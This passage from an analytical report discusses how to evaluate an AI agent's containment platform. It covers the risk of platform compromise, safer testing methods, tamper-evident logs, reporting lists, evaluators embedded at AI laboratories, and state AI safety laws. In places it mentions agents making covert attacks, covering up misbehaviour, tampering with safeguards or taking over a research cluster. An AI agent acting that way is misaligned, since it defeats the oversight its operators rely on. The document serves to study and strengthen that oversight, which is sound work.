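A hundredfold uncertainty about the platform changes the total by a factor of about three with the weaker safeguards and about 21 with the stronger ones. With the stronger safeguards, the evaluation therefore provides very little information unless somebody can narrow the range.

The company can also calculate the value of P(C) above which platform compromise adds more risk than safeguard failure. If P(harm given C) stays at 50%, that value is about 2% for the weaker safeguards and about 0.2% for the stronger ones. Judging whether P(C) is above or below 0.2% is easier than estimating it exactly.

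P(C) is still hard to estimate from experience. Statisticians use a "rule of three": if an event has not happened in n independent trials, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that P(C) is below 0.2%, a company would need about 1,500 reliable, independent checks that found no compromise. Daily checks of one cloud account aren't independent, because an account that was sound yesterday will usually be sound today. The evidence will therefore have to come mainly from the platform's design and from outside tests, and the final estimate will depend partly on judgement.

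**Testing the platform can cause the harm it is meant to prevent.** In 2026, agents in several evaluations broke into real organisations' systems. Evaluators can reduce this risk by testing on a replica that holds no real credentials and connects to nothing else. They can also have people carry out the attacks on the platform, so that no agent practises them. Showing a monitor records of earlier attacks is safer still, because no agent has to run. METR's exercise at Anthropic produced records of agents making covert attacks, and METR expects these to help improve Anthropic's monitoring.

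Engineers build a replica from what they know about the real system, so they will leave out the forgotten connection or the shared credential, which is the sort of thing that failed in 2026. A replica test should therefore come with an inspection of the real system's settings, which doesn't require attacking anything. The company can, however, run shutdown drills on the real system during ordinary work, because a successful drill merely stops the agent.

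**Evaluators who work on the developer's platform depend on the system they are judging.** When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic, all the nonpublic evidence it listed came from Anthropic: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Evaluators who work inside a company can look for evidence themselves, but they normally use the company's tools. If an intruder or an agent has altered the logs, the evaluators will read the altered version. METR argued in October that, as AI systems begin to cover up misbehaviour, companies should protect the tools for observing them as security-critical infrastructure.

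An evaluator can depend less on the platform, without building a separate one, by keeping the hashes of a tamper-evident log on its own machines and choosing at random which records to examine.

The evaluator also becomes a trusted party, since it learns a great deal about how the safeguards work. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which was for publicly available models, and had later probed its public infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), the organisation sorts information into six levels and tells only the researchers directly involved about unreleased models, which they refer to by codename. These precautions seem sensible, but an evaluation report should still list the evaluator among the trusted components.

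### What an evaluation should report

The risk formula suggests what a reader needs in order to use a result:

1. **Components trusted.** Without this list, nobody can tell what would count as C.
2. **Evidence for each component.** This is the basis for any estimate of P(C). It should include the date and whoever produced the evidence.
3. **Shared dependencies.** They determine how many safeguards fail together, and so P(harm given C).
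4. **Exclusions.** These are the attacks that the evaluators did not consider, the components they could not examine, and any information that the developer withheld.
5. **Changes that void the result.** All the probabilities describe the system at one time, and both the agent and the platform will change.

Evaluators already do some of this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, begins with the exact dates it covers. It also states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it promised a further review if changes in Anthropic's final public version materially affected METR's opinions. A containment report needs the same kind of commitment, but for changes to the system rather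 than to a document.

Suppose that the software company in the running example uses Cedar as its policy engine and gVisor for its sandbox. Over 300 attempts, a red team failed to get a harmful change into the product, so by the rule of three the failure rate on a sound platform is probably below 1%. The company has also run one shutdown drill. These results are invented, but the first two parts of its report might look like this:

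| Trusted component | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and firmware | The makers' documentation | The company has checked no attestation report |
| Hypervisor and management plane | The cloud provider's published design and outside audits | Nobody outside the provider can confirm which code is running |
| Identity system and secrets store | The provider's account, and the company's review of its own permissions | No independent test |
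| Sandbox and driving program | gVisor's public code and long use; 300 red-team attempts | The company wrote the driving program, and few people have attacked it |
| Policy engine and its rules | Proofs about Cedar's design and random tests of its code | One engineer reviewed the rules |
| Agent's model and monitor | Error rates from the 300 attempts | The rates hold only for the models and instructions tested |
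| Package mirror and build pipeline | A review of their settings | The red team did not attack either |
| Log store | Hashes that the evaluator keeps on its own machines | Nothing shows that the original entries were true |
| Reviewers and staff on call | In the drill, staff stopped the agent 25 minutes after the monitor failed | The drill took place on a weekday afternoon |
| Evaluator | Its published security policy | The company has not tested it |

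The shared dependencies would come next. One identity system controls the policy engine, the log store and the reviewers' accounts. The agent and the monitor use the same model provider. One pipeline builds both the product and the driving program.

The exclusions would include physical attacks on the servers, dishonest staff at the cloud provider, covert channels, attacks that the agent spreads over several tasks, and backdoors in either model. Some of these are serious enough that a reader might reasonably accept the result for a company that makes accounting software but not for one that makes medical devices.

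Five changes would void an evaluation's result: a different agent model, a different monitor or new monitor instructions, a wider permission or newly approved destination, a move to another cloud or sandbox, and an incident that affects any trusted component. Ordinary security patches should not be on this list. If they were, engineers would have a reason to delay them, and the platform would become less secure. A better policy would be to repeat a short set of tests after each patch and the full evaluation after a listed change.

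Even without a good estimate of P(C), the company could conclude that if P(C) is below 1% and half of the attempts succeed on a compromised platform, total risk is below 1.5%.

Publishing the complete report would give attackers a list of weaknesses. The company could share the full version with its evaluator and larger customers, and publish a shorter one that names the components, the dates and the exclusions. Readers of the short version would have to rely on the evaluator, so it matters who the evaluator is and what it may see.

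### Evaluators inside the laboratories

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, and can use internal tools. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

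That power has already had a large effect. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

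That assessment was about how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so it isn't evidence about containment. But a review of containment would probably have the same problem, because network and permission diagrams are sensitive too. The public would learn METR's judgement but little of the basis for it. This would still be much better than an ordinary confidential audit, because METR has the right to say what is missing.

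*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published a month before the arrangement began, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, isn't meaningfully independent and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The essay quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

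The point about authority is the strongest. A bank can't dismiss its regulator, but Anthropic could presumably end METR's access. Still, "no" goes too far when the purpose is to check a containment report. METR can find flaws in a monitor without any authority, and it has found several. It would need authority to make Anthropic stop using the monitor, and nobody outside the government has that.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The company's rules cover the scope of each assessment, a secure workspace on its premises, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the mechanisms that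 control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

Both pilots are worth doing, but neither is mainly about the machines and networks beneath the models. Apollo will look at models during internal deployment and could learn whether an agent has tried to tamper with its safeguards, but not necessarily whether the tampering would have worked.

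Apollo also negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and has already used that right. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the restrictions might leave the group unable to reach a definitive finding. Other researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements don't provide the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

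These disputes matter for what a report excludes. An assessor who could not examine the identity system can still produce a useful result if the report discloses the gap. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that assessing a whole company periodically looks much more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale. This is especially true for the platform, which changes between model releases.

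### What three states require

State laws give some of these checks a legal basis, at least for the largest developers. DLA Piper (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as very similar in scope and substance, except that only Illinois requires an audit.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
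| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, starting in 2028 |

California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to comply with the framework they publish on how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, so a false description of their practices has legal consequences. The framework must also cover cybersecurity. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, California developers must report before each major release whether they used third-party evaluators, but they may redact security-sensitive details from the framework.

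The incident rules are less useful for learning about platform compromise. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights as reportable incidents, but only when they result in death or injury. If an agent took over a research cluster and hurt nobody, the incident would have to qualify under another part of the definition. In the same chapter, the California Legislature exempts developers' reports from the state's public records law, so a company may not learn that a component it relies on has failed elsewhere, even though officials may.

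Illinois goes further with an act, signed on July 6, that requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the revenue threshold at $500 million in the previous year, and the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the required framework covers cybersecurity and the risks from models that a developer uses internally, and the law includes rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use, as Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) notes.

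Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from transparency to verification. For containment, how much auditors verify will depend largely on what the developer's framework covers. An auditor checking compliance can confirm that the developer tests its monitors as promised. But if the framework never mentions the package mirror or the identity system, a compliant developer could still have a serious weakness in either. A developer that put the five-part reporting list into its framework would give the auditor something much more specific to check, and would be legally bound to keep it up to date.

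The software company in the example is far below the revenue threshold, so none of these duties apply to it. It could benefit indirectly if its model provider has to publish audit results. It would have to arrange checks of the cloud provider, the sandbox and its own staff itself, or ask for them in a contract.
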